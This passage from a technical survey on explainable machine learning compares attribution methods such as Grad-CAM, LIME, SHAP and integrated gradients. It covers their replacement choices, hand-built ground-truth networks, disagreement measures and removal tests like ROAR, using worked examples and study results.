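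The weights matter when superpixels interact. Suppose a network recognises a bicycle whenever at least one wheel is visible, and each wheel is one superpixel. KernelSHAP gives each wheel half the credit. If LIME's weighting is so narrow that the copy with both wheels hidden gets very little weight, LIME gives each wheel almost no credit, as occlusion does.

Grad-CAM removes nothing. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, small grids that record where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell and averages it over each map to get one weight per map. It then multiplies the maps by their weights, adds them up, sets negative totals to 0 and stretches the result to the size of the picture:

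αₖ = average over all cells of ∂y/∂Aᵏ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Here y is the class score and Aᵏ is feature map k. Suppose one map has the values (2, 0) in two cells and a weight of 1, and another has (0, 3) and a weight of −1. The weighted sum is (2, −3), but Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero and shows (2, 0). The right-hand cell lowers the score, but on the heatmap it looks the same as a cell with no effect. To show such cells, *Grad-CAM* proposes a variant that reverses the sign of the gradient.

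The grid is also coarse. With 14 × 14 cells, each cell covers 256 pixels of a 224 × 224 picture, and with 7 × 7 it covers 1,024. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, point out that stretching the grid to the size of the picture adds artefacts, and that earlier layers have finer grids but give noisier maps.

| Method | What counts as one feature | What replaces it | Negative scores |
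|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | A square of chosen size | Usually grey | Yes |
| LIME | A superpixel | Grey or an average colour | Yes, but often not shown |
| KernelSHAP on segments | A superpixel | A colour the user chooses | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | A cell of a convolutional layer | Nothing | No |

The Grad-CAM paper used occlusion maps as its standard of faithfulness. Over 2,510 images, Grad-CAM's maps had a rank correlation of 0.254 with the occlusion maps, which was higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation but still far from agreement.

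LIME can miss even the main object in a picture because of the colour used to replace superpixels. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) tried eight simple colour rules for LIME on a photograph of a sticking plaster, including black, the average colour of the picture and the average colour of the neighbouring superpixels. None of them made the plaster the most important superpixel. According to the paper, LIME works poorly when the new colour is close to the old one, or when the outline of the superpixel reveals what was there. LIME did identify the plaster when the gaps were filled with realistic generated content. This is one picture, so it shows only that the failure can happen.

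### Two ways of filling in missing values

Tables raise the same question, and there researchers have worked out the answers more precisely. The average output v(S) in the Shapley formula depends on how the data supply the missing features. Let x_S be the known values and X_R the missing ones. The marginal approach draws the missing values from the whole dataset, whatever the known values are:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

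The conditional approach draws them only from cases that match the known values:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

Suppose a school has eight year groups of equal size, divided into four stages of two consecutive years each. A model predicts a pupil's test score as year + 4 · stage. The average year is 4.5 and the average stage is 2.5, so the average prediction is 14.5. For a pupil in year 8, and therefore stage 4, the prediction is 24.

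With marginal filling-in, the year alone gives 8 + 10 = 18 and the stage alone gives 4.5 + 16 = 20.5. The Shapley values are 3.5 for the year and 6 for the stage. With conditional filling-in, knowing the year determines the stage, so the year alone gives 24. Knowing the stage leaves years 7 and 8 possible, so the stage alone gives 23.5. The Shapley values are then 5 for the year and 4.5 for the stage, which reverses their ranking.

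*RelShap* (2026) develops a third version for such cases. This version uses the rule to get the stage from the year, but fills in the average year when only the stage is known. For this pupil, it gives 6.5 to the year and 3 to the stage. Each of the three pairs adds up to 9.5, the difference between 24 and 14.5.

If the features were independent, the cases that match the known year would have the same mix of stages as the whole dataset, so both approaches would average the same outputs.

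Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, then approximated them with marginal averages by assuming independent features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal averages are the right definition, because dropping a feature is an intervention on the model's input. They therefore consider it a mistake to try to improve SHAP by making it more conditional. Recent versions of TreeSHAP, the widely used program for tree models, use marginal averages by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

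The drawback is that the model must process pupils who cannot exist, such as one in year 8 and stage 1. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) also tested a version that draws every missing feature separately, which produces even more impossible combinations. Analysts rated this version's explanations the clearest, which is evidence that they are plausible but does not show whether the scores describe the model any better.

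### A network that counts coloured pixels

Nobody knows what should replace removed pixels in a photograph. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this uncertainty in *AttributionLab* by designing both the images and the network.

Zhang and colleagues first showed why designing the images is not enough. They trained a network on two images, one per class. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both correctly. It still did so when shown only the edge objects, but with only the central objects it got one of two right, no better than guessing. Training on two images is an extreme case, so the experiment shows that the Rashomon effect can undermine a designed dataset, but not how often it does.

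They therefore set the weights of a convolutional network by hand. Its task is to name the most common colour among four patches on a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20). Each patch is a triangle, square or circle with its own colour. Inside a patch, each pixel has an even chance of being that colour or the background colour.

The network first has to recognise exact colours. A few ReLU units can test whether a whole number x is greater than i:

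T(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

The result is 1 if it is and 0 if not. Two such tests identify a single number N, because only N is greater than N − 1 but not greater than N:

I(x, N) = ReLU(T(x, N − 1) − T(x, N))

To detect the orange (255, 127, 0), the network adds up the results for the three colour values, subtracts 2 and applies another ReLU. A pixel of exactly that colour gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. If any value is off by one, the result is 0. Later layers count the detections of each colour, and a softmax turns the four counts into probabilities.

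To imitate how trained networks react to inputs unlike their training data, Zhang and colleagues also added channels that switch on for any colour other than the four patch colours and the background. They connected these channels to the counting layers with random weights. As a result, even black, which looks almost the same as the background to a person, makes the network's output unpredictable.

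The ground truth assigns +1 to each pixel of the winning colour, −1 to each pixel of a losing colour and 0 to each background pixel, so every foreground pixel matters equally. This is exact for the counts but a simplification for the probabilities. For example, if the four colours have 100, 90, 50 and 40 pixels, removing a pixel of the colour with 50 affects the winner's probability far less than removing a pixel of the runner-up.

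### Precision, recall and a pass mark

A heatmap has continuous scores, so Zhang and colleagues used "soft" versions of the usual measures. If aⱼ is the score of pixel j and gⱼ its ground truth, then

precision = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|aⱼ|

recall = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|gⱼ|

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the credit that falls on relevant pixels. Before calculating recall, they divide the positive scores by the largest positive score and the negative scores by the absolute value of the most negative one. They calculate all three measures for the positive pixels, the negative pixels, and both together, ignoring sign. A method passes if its F1 score is at least 0.5.

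| Method | Setting | Result at a pass mark of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | True background as replacement | Pass |
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | Black as replacement | Fail |
| LIME | Superpixels from Segment Anything | Pass, also at 0.6 |
| LIME | Superpixels from Quickshift | Pass, but fail at 0.6 |
| LIME | Superpixels from Felzenszwalb's algorithm | Fail |
| DeepSHAP | All relevant pixels, signs ignored | Pass |
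| DeepSHAP | Positive or negative pixels only | Fail |
| Grad-CAM, information bottleneck, extremal perturbation | Positive pixels only | Pass |

The result for integrated gradients follows partly from how the method is defined. If the reference is the background colour, no background pixel differs from it, so every background pixel scores zero whatever the network computes. Even a network with random weights would give perfect precision when signs are ignored. With black as the reference, the background pixels differ from it by 20 in each colour value, and integrated gradients gave them random positive and negative scores. The test therefore confirms that the choice of reference matters, but it is weak evidence that integrated gradients reflects how the network computes its output once the reference is right.

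LIME's results depend on algorithms that divide the image into superpixels without using the network being explained. Quickshift and Felzenszwalb's algorithm group similar neighbouring pixels, while Segment Anything is a large trained model that outlines objects. The mixture of colours inside the patches also limits LIME's scores. If a superpixel fits the winning patch perfectly, about half its pixels are still background, so precision is about 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.67. If the superpixel is twice as large as the patch, precision falls to 0.25 and F1 to 0.4, which counts as a fail. Zhang and colleagues also applied LIME to two networks trained on photographs, where Segment Anything gave tidier maps that looked more sensible to people. Nobody knows the correct maps for those networks, so this is evidence that the maps are plausible but little evidence about whether they are faithful.

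DeepSHAP credited the right pixels but often gave negative scores to pixels of the winning colour and positive scores to pixels of losing colours. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it can find relevant features but not the direction of their effect. They saw similarly mixed signs on neighbouring pixels in a network trained on photographs. But they list a black reference among DeepSHAP's settings, and a black reference makes the colour network unpredictable, so it may have caused some of the wrong signs.

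Grad-CAM, the information-bottleneck method and extremal perturbation can show only positive contributions. The information-bottleneck method limits how much information passes through a hidden layer while keeping what is needed for the prediction. Extremal perturbation searches for a small region that preserves the output. Because all three make smooth maps, Zhang and colleagues compared them with a smoothed ground truth. The information-bottleneck method did best. Grad-CAM found most of the positive pixels but lost precision when it stretched its grid to the size of the input, and extremal perturbation included pixels that did not contribute.

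A second hand-built network counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30. The usual reference, black, is the right one for this network because it matches the background, and LRP, DeepSHAP and integrated gradients all had nearly perfect precision and recall. Guided backpropagation also highlighted black pixels inside the patches.

### Testing the tests

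Zhang and colleagues also checked three of the removal tests that researchers use when they have no ground truth. Deletion replaces the highest-scoring pixels first, and the class probability should fall quickly if the map is good. Insertion adds pixels to a blank canvas, starting with the highest-scoring, and the probability should rise quickly. Sensitivity-n replaces n random pixels, repeats this 100 times and correlates the change in the output with the sum of the replaced pixels' scores.

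Zhang and colleagues applied these tests, with black as the replacement, to two colour-counting networks, one that reacts to unseen colours and one that, according to the main text, does not. For each network, they ranked eight attribution methods by each test and compared these rankings with the ranking by F1 score. The last two columns below are calculated from the ranks they list for each method.

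| Test | Reported, reacts to unseen colours | Reported, does not react | From listed ranks, reacts | From listed ranks, does not react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 | −0.36 | 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 | −0.19 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

The reported correlations do not match the listed ranks, so the exact figures are unreliable. In both versions, the tests agree better with the truth when the network does not react to unseen colours. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removal tests are unreliable when the network reacts to such colours.

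The size of the effect is uncertain for other reasons too. With only eight methods, a rank correlation below about 0.74 could easily be due to chance. The two comparisons also use different F1 scores, one for positive pixels only and the other for all relevant pixels. The appendix also contradicts the main text by describing the second network as one with uniform counting weights that still has the channels for unseen colours, and by concluding that the correlations did not improve much.

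On the network that counts white pixels, the correlations were 0.94 for insertion, 0.98 for deletion and 1.00 for sensitivity-n. Ordinary removal tests don't work on this network because removing 30 white pixels leaves the remainder unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues adapted the tests to check whether each single pixel changed the output. This amounts to counting white pixels, and the ground truth also consists of the white pixels, so high correlations were almost guaranteed.

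### Replacement choices in a trained flood detector

*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* shows the effects of these choices using a trained network and real images. The network, a convolutional U-Net, labels each pixel as water or background. The researchers trained and tested it on about 450 satellite radar images from eleven floods. They scored a region by replacing it and measuring the change in the average probability of water across the rest of the area that the network had marked as water.

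They compared squares of 8 × 8, 32 × 32 and 128 × 128 pixels and superpixels of similar sizes. Larger regions got higher scores because replacing more of the image changes the output more. Larger regions also mixed water and land, so a narrow river could get a different score depending on whether a square or a superpixel covered it. Smaller regions gave more detailed maps but took longer, because the network has to process a new image for each region. An image of 512 × 512 pixels contains 4,096 of the smallest squares and 16 of the largest.

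Five kinds of replacement then produced different maps for the same predictions:

- The lowest value in the image made background regions look more important than water. Water reflects little radar back to the satellite, so a very low value looks like water, and the replacement added false water to dry land.
- The average background value made water support the prediction in some images and count against it in others.
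- A random value based on the surrounding pixels gave similar but more varied maps.
- A patch from another image also gave similar maps on average, since most patches in the dataset are background.
- Shuffling the pixels inside the region kept their values but destroyed their arrangement, and mostly highlighted the edges between water and land.

The patch from another image corresponds roughly to marginal filling-in. The random value based on the surroundings is closer to conditional filling-in, although it ignores texture and shape. The two methods gave similar results here because most of the data is background, not because neighbouring regions are independent.

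The researchers then tested the maps by deletion. They first replaced pixels with random noise, but the network classified the noise as water wherever it appeared. They instead replaced water pixels with the average background value and background pixels with the average water value. They measured the overlap between predicted and actual water with the Dice score, where 1 is a perfect match. With maps based on the lowest value, the score stayed close to 0.8 for much of the deletion. With maps based on the average background value, it fell to about 0.3 after 30% of the image was replaced in one group of scenes and after 10% in another, but it fell much later in other groups.

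No single replacement was best overall. Maps that ranked water first did better, but the test favours them. It counts only the pixels that the network had marked as water and paints them to look like background, so any ranking that starts with water will lower the score early. A map that copied the network's output would do well. The researchers suspect that pixel shuffling sometimes passed for the wrong reason, because breaking up small patches of water makes them look important when the network is reacting to the broken edges.

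Since nobody knows the correct map for the flood detector, the study cannot determine which replacement is right. It does show that changing the replacement can reverse the sign of a region's score in a trained network, so the problem in AttributionLab is not just a product of artificial colours.

### What the hand-built network cannot tell about transformers

Zhang and colleagues designed their test to refute general claims. A single convolutional network on which a method fails is enough to disprove the claim that the method is faithful for all of them. A pass proves very little, because the method may fail on another network. Neither result carries over to transformers, which Zhang and colleagues did not test, leaving attention layers to future work.

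The colour-counting network has no attention layers. It adds up separate detections, so a method explaining it never has to divide credit between an attention weight and the value it multiplies. A method could therefore do perfectly on this network and still divide that credit badly.

The network also differs from trained networks of any kind. It is about the size of a small image network, with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters in one version, but it treats a colour that is off by one as completely unknown. Trained networks usually respond more gradually, so a slightly wrong reference may do less damage in them. They can also react in ways that random connections do not imitate, as the flood detector did when it mistook noise for water. Only experiments on transformers can show how a trained transformer reacts to a grey patch.

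Domeniconi and colleagues come closer to such an experiment. They placed six kinds of geometric shape on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books and trained four networks, including a transformer called Swin-Tiny. All four reached about 99% accuracy. Every class had the same backgrounds, so the background did not help predict the class, and the researchers took the pixels of the shape as the correct explanation. But a transformer may use only part of a shape, such as its corners. Ruling this out would require setting a transformer's attention weights by hand, as Zhang and colleagues did with the weights of their convolutional network.

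## Measuring disagreement and scoring against a known answer

Domeniconi and colleagues could check their heatmaps against a known answer because they had placed the shapes in the pictures themselves. Nobody knows the correct importance scores for the inputs to a bank's loan model, so a researcher can only measure how much two methods agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) proposed six measures of agreement in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, after asking data scientists what they would call a disagreement.

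### Six measures on four features

Suppose a loan model uses four features, and two methods explain the same decision with these invented scores:

| | Income | Debt | Savings | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 5 | −4 | 2 | 1 |
| Method B | 3 | −6 | −2 | 1 |

Ranked by absolute size, A's order is income, debt, savings, age. B has debt ahead of income and is otherwise the same. Four of the measures use only the k highest-ranked features of each method. With k = 3:

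- Feature agreement is the share of the top k that the two methods have in common. Both top threes contain income, debt and savings, so it is 3/3 = 1.
- Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if its sign is the same in both. Income and debt qualify, so it is 2/3.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if its position is the same in both. Only savings qualifies, so it is 1/3.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same sign and the same position. Savings has opposite signs, so it is 0.

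The other two measures apply to any set of features the user cares about, here all four. Rank correlation is

1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two positions. Income and debt each move by one place, so the result is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order. Only income and debt swap places, so it is 5/6.

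The same two explanations can score anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on the measure and the value of k, so an agreement score means little unless both are stated. With k = 2, sign agreement rises to 1 and rank agreement falls to 0. With k = 4, feature agreement is 1 for any two methods.

Unrelated rankings don't necessarily score 0 either. Krishna and colleagues used k = 5 on a dataset with seven features. Any two sets of five features chosen from seven share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6. Two random rankings would average 0.71 on feature agreement but only 0.14 on rank agreement. Yet the researchers used the same threshold for both measures, counting any value below 0.75 as a non-trivial disagreement.

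### What data scientists call a disagreement

Krishna and colleagues developed the measures from half-hour interviews with 25 data scientists at three US technology and finance companies. All 25 used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work, and 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction. Twenty-one (84%) had often found that the methods disagreed. Krishna and colleagues recruited the participants through groups that specialise in explainable machine learning, so the figure may not hold for data scientists in general.

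Most participants looked at the top five to ten features, and 21 objected if two methods named different ones. Participants also cared about differences in sign (19 of them), in order (18), and in the relative order of particular features, such as whether salary counted for more than credit score (16). But 24 thought the scores were not comparable between methods, because LIME's scores are the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP's add up to a probability.

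That is why none of the six measures uses the size of the scores. A method whose scores were all double those of method A would agree with A perfectly.

One participant described a refused loan for which one explanation showed the applicant's bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it counting in the applicant's favour. The participant would trust the prediction given the first explanation but not the second. Both explanations were for the same model and applicant, so the choice of explanation software would have decided whether the model looked trustworthy.

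### How much the methods disagreed

Krishna and colleagues applied LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad to four datasets. The two tabular datasets were COMPAS, with seven features for each criminal defendant, and German Credit, with 20 for each loan applicant. They trained four kinds of model on each table and used the gradient-based methods only on the logistic regression and the neural network, because the other two were tree models, which have no gradients. The remaining datasets were news articles, classified by an LSTM, and photographs, classified by a standard image network.

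For the neural network on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several defendants. But the gradient and SmoothGrad, which measure sensitivity, agreed strongly with each other, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients, which measure contributions. Neither method in the first pair agreed well with either method in the second. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative only if both methods share settings such as the reference value and the way of altering inputs. By this standard, a conflict between the gradient and KernelSHAP is unsurprising, because they calculate different quantities.

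The methods disagreed at least as much on the neural network as on the logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so methods may produce different false explanations. But even exact methods should disagree more as a model becomes less linear, since several of them give identical scores on a linear model with a reference of zero. German Credit sometimes produced more disagreement than COMPAS, but disagreement did not change drastically on two further tables, with 54 and 128 features.

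| Data | Methods compared | Measure | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Most pairs | Rank agreement, top 11 words | Below 0.1 |
| News | Gradient and gradient times input | Feature agreement, top 11 words | 0.61 |
| News | LIME with the others, average | Rank correlation | 0.273 |
| News | KernelSHAP with the others, average | Rank correlation | 0.113 |
| Photographs, superpixels | LIME and KernelSHAP | Rank correlation | 0.898 |
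| Photographs, superpixels | LIME and KernelSHAP | Rank agreement | 0.848 |
| Photographs, pixels | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation | 0.001 |

The news figures are low partly because rankings rarely match by chance. Eleven words are about a quarter of an average text, so two random rankings would put the same word in a given position only about 2% of the time. Krishna and colleagues took the contrast between superpixels and pixels to suggest that disagreement depends on how finely an image is divided. They may be right, but the comparison changes the methods as well as the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, which were used on superpixels, are closely related, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which were used on pixels, measure different things.

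### How people chose between conflicting explanations

In a separate online study, 25 people, 12 of whom had also given interviews, saw five pairs of bar charts explaining predictions by the COMPAS neural network. Thirteen participants were academics and twelve worked in industry. Both charts in a pair were for the same defendant, and participants who noticed any disagreement said which chart they would rely on.

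They judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret because the main text describes the examples as chosen for high disagreement, while the appendix describes them as the ones with the highest rank correlation, which would mean low disagreement.

Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements involving it, compared with 7.0% for gradient times input. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". About a third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent the paper was. Another third were that one chart matched their intuition better, and 23% were that LIME or SHAP suits tabular data. Participants can use intuition to judge whether a chart is plausible, but not whether it describes the network accurately. One of the more useful answers was from a participant who declined to choose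 because one method compared the defendant with a baseline and the other described the model's behaviour on similar inputs.

Fourteen participants said they encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven resolved them by rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no clear way to resolve them. Only two proposed measuring how well each explanation fitted the model. The often-repeated figure of 86% who use ad hoc rules or are unsure therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

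### The precision trap

Agreement between methods does not show that they are correct. For example, LRP-0 and gradient times input agree perfectly on the network that computes min(x, 1) at x = 2, but both miss the contribution of x. To find out which methods are right, we have to compare them against a known answer.

Usually the known answer is a mask that labels each feature 1 if it is relevant and 0 if it is not. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) treats attribution as a search for the 1s. Every feature that scores at least t counts as found, and

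precision(t) = TP / (TP + FP)

recall(t) = TP / P

where TP is the number of relevant features found, FP the number of irrelevant features found and P the number of relevant features. Lowering t step by step traces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under it is called AUC-PR. A related score, AUC-ROC, is the chance that a random relevant feature scores above a random irrelevant one.

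Other measures need no threshold. Arras and colleagues use mass accuracy, the share of credit that falls on relevant features, and rank accuracy, the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that are relevant, where K is the number of relevant pixels. The pointing game checks only whether the highest-scoring feature is relevant. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for time series, includes all three. Clark and colleagues favour mass accuracy because a model may use only some of the relevant pixels, and this measure doesn't penalise a map for leaving out the rest.

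On a clean dataset every label is 1, so other measures break down along with mass accuracy. There are no false positives, so precision is 1 at every threshold and AUC-PR is 1. Rank accuracy and the pointing game are also 1 for any map. AUC-ROC is undefined because there are no irrelevant features to compare with. *xaitimesynth* can correct its AUC scores for the share of relevant features, but a correction that divides by the share of irrelevant features would divide by 0 here.

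Some measures give a wrong map a higher score than the correct one. Suppose the loan model simply adds up four terms and method A's scores, (5, −4, 2, 1), are the true contributions. With a mask of four 1s, the soft recall that Zhang and colleagues use ignores the scores' signs, divides each score by the largest, and averages the results. The true contributions get (1 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2)/4 = 0.6, while a map that gives every feature a score of 1 gets a perfect recall of 1.

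The problem remains when almost all of the inputs matter. If 90% of the pixels are relevant, a random map has a precision of about 0.9, so a high precision may be no better than chance.

Only the size, order and sign of the scores can then distinguish the methods, and these can also conflict with one another. The table compares three maps with the true contributions.

| Map | Mass accuracy | Correct signs | Correlation with truth | Average absolute error | Sum |
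|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method B (3, −6, −2, 1) | 1 | 3 of 4 | 0.91 | 2 | −4 |
| Truth doubled (10, −8, 4, 2) | 1 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Uniform (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 3 of 4 | Undefined | 2.5 | 4 |

Method B has a high correlation even though its scores add up to −4 instead of 4. The doubled map has a perfect correlation but the largest average error of the three. Only the uniform map's scores add up to the right total, so checking completeness can't replace comparing the scores with the known answer.

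The right measure depends on what the designer knows. Sometimes the designer knows only that a feature matters more to one model than to another. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained such pairs of models and checked whether attribution methods scored the feature higher for the first model.

| What the designer knows | Suitable measure | Usable if every input matters? |
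|---|---|---|
| Which features are relevant | Mass accuracy, precision, AUC | No |
| Several sets of features, each of which is enough | Whether the top-ranked features match one of the sets | Only if some inputs are unnecessary for the particular example |
| The order of importance | Rank correlation | Yes |
| The direction of each effect | Sign agreement, or separate precision for positive and negative features | Yes |
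| Each feature's contribution | Correlation together with absolute error | Yes, with the same reference value |
| A feature matters more to one model than to another | The difference between its scores in the two models | Yes |

### Removal tests

When the correct explanation isn't known, researchers usually remove features and see how the model's output changes. The deletion and insertion tests from the previous section are still common. They reduce each map to the area under a curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts one area from the other to compare methods on 1,000 images, and repeats the test with two kinds of replacement because the result depends on that choice.

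*Back to the Baseline* shows that this sensitivity occurs even in a linear model. It proves that if zeros replace the removed features, gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion get the best possible deletion score. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the gradient and SmoothGrad score best. The investment example shows why. Setting an amount to zero changes the forecast by its whole contribution, which is larger for the bonds, so the test rewards methods that rank features by contribution. Adding up to a dollar changes the forecast in proportion to the slope, which is larger for the shares, so the test rewards methods that rank features by slope.

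On a trained image network, the insertion ranking was much steadier than the deletion ranking across 11 replacements, but this was because of a flaw in the test. Insertion starts from a blank or scrambled image, and about 80% of the score came from images very unlike the training data, so the test favours whatever most quickly makes the image resemble that data. The network also confidently predicted a class when shown most of the replacements alone, so they did not work as empty inputs.

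Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network loses because altered pictures are unfamiliar to it. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on such pictures reached 63.53%, so the pictures still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

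"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" concludes that a removal test should include retraining, and calls its version ROAR, for "remove and retrain". ROAR removes the top-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains five new networks and measures how far accuracy falls. Removing the pixels ranked highest by the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy no more than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map, but two variants, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging and one that takes their variance, did far better than random removal.

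Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which four were informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the uninformative features, so the worst ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had removed the uninformative 75% of the features.

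Retraining also has limitations. As Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained network is not the one whose explanations are being evaluated. It can also rely on a redundant copy of a removed feature, just as the alarm still sounds with one smoke detector. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) adds that retraining measures how informative the selected features are on average and does not directly assess the explanation of any one prediction. The test can fail completely when every input is relevant. If an experimenter removes either switch of the lamp and retrains, accuracy drops to 50%, so both possible rankings of the switches get the same result.

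Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring a map usually improves its ROAR score. Blurring lowered the retrained model's accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though it uses neither the model nor the image and so cannot add information about the model. The shape of the removed area is probably responsible, because blurring a map makes the removed pixels cluster into blocks. Accuracy was 28% when half of each bird photograph was removed as one random block, compared with 71% when half was removed as scattered pixels.

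ROAD, a later test, fills the gaps with estimated values instead of retraining. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) recounts that ROAD's designers had found that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. Schwenke and Atzmueller saw the same kind of leak in their logic tables. Blurring also improved the ROAD score, in 78 of 81 comparisons. Removal tests ranked methods poorly on the version of Zhang and colleagues' network that reacted to unseen colours, even with a known answer to check against.

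### Connect Four with hidden colours

A search for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a network's answer can exploit the same weakness. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) shows a search of this kind, run on a photograph of a bird, that selected pixels in the shape of a new bird's head. The network still answered "bird", but because of the shape the search had created.

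Their remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs from the start. In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping coloured pieces into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four pieces wins. The researchers trained a network through self-play, and on every turn they hid the colours of a random share of the pieces, up to half. The network's input still included which squares were occupied, which is enough to determine the legal moves. Pieces of unknown colour were therefore normal inputs, and the researchers did not have to invent replacements for them.

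Hiding colours made the network weaker but still competent. It won 66% of its games against a search program that could simulate 1,000 games, while a network trained on full boards won 94%. It also played worse as the researchers hid more colours, so the colours were useful to it.

In the tournament, an attribution method explained the move the network would have made on the full board. The researchers summed the absolute scores for each piece's colour and revealed the highest-scoring half of the colours. The same network then chose its actual move from this partial board. Its opponent was the same network with another method choosing the colours. Each pair of methods played 1,000 games, and a draw counted as half a win. The field also included a player given the whole board, one given a random half, and FW, which searches for a small set of colours that preserves the network's chosen move.

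These are some of the win rates Wäldchen and colleagues reported. Each is the share of games the method on the left won against the opponent at the top.

| Method | Full board | DeepSHAP | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 26.3% | – | 57.3% | 74.2% | 87.1% |
| Guided backpropagation | 25.4% | 50.2% | 57.9% | 76.5% | 86.1% |
| FW | 29.4% | 50.1% | 58.7% | 74.2% | 84.8% |
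| Gradient | 21.7% | 42.7% | – | 68.6% | 81.9% |
| Deep Taylor | 22.6% | 43.3% | 49.7% | 68.1% | 80.5% |
| LRP-ε | 16.7% | 39.2% | 48.7% | 67.7% | 81.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 11.3% | 25.9% | 31.4% | – | 67.6% |

DeepSHAP, guided backpropagation and FW performed best and were nearly level. The gradient, deep Taylor and LRP-ε formed a second group, which lost to the leaders by roughly 57 to 43 or more. Over 1,000 games, chance alone shifts a win rate by about 1.6 percentage points, so the gap between the groups is real, but most differences within them could be chance. SmoothGrad came last of the attribution methods, perhaps because adding noise to a board doesn't produce another valid board.

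For a more direct check, the researchers collected 500 positions in which the network was at least 90% sure of a winning move. They took the three pieces that the move would complete into a line of four as the correct explanation, and counted how many of them each method ranked in its top three.

DeepSHAP and guided backpropagation did well here too. The gradient and LRP-ε, from the second group, also clearly beat Shapley values estimated by sampling, which still found at least two of the three pieces on at least 75% of the boards. FW did worse than sampling and often chose pieces that led the network to the right move for a different reason.

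FW won games because it looks for colours that keep the network's move the same, which is nearly what the tournament rewards. It can do this without finding the pieces behind the original decision. The tournament also ignores information in a map that a reader would use. Doubling all of a method's scores or reversing every sign would not change its play, since only the choice of the top half matters.

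Winning shows that the revealed colours were useful to this network. The partly hidden boards are much closer to its training data than a half-grey photograph is to an ordinary one, although training hid colours at random and the methods hide them selectively. Useful colours may still not be a faithful explanation of the network's play. Someone could probably win many games by revealing the colours that a perfect Connect Four program identifies as important, without examining the network. Those colours would explain the position on the board, but they would match the colours the network relied on only where it happened to play like the program.

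The check on winning positions comes closer to faithfulness, but it assumes that the network recognised the win by the three pieces in line, and it covers only the last move of a game, when the reason for a move is unusually clear. In quieter positions nobody knows which pieces the network relied on. With most of the colours hidden, the network chose moves almost at random, even in a version trained with up to all the colours hidden. Wäldchen and colleagues suspect this is why sampled Shapley values did better when the calculation never hid more than half the colours. Training on incomplete inputs makes them familiar to the network, but it does not guarantee that its answers to them are meaningful.

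## What disagreement says about faithfulness and about users' expectations

An agreement score shows how far two explanations differ, but not whether either is mistaken. That depends on what each method claims to compute.

If two methods are meant to compute the same quantity but return different numbers, at least one of them is wrong. The two conflicting Shapley value estimates from Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues are an example. If the methods compute different quantities, both can be right. The flu patient's scores of (3, 2, 4) and (3, 2, 0) come from the same weights, and both are correct.

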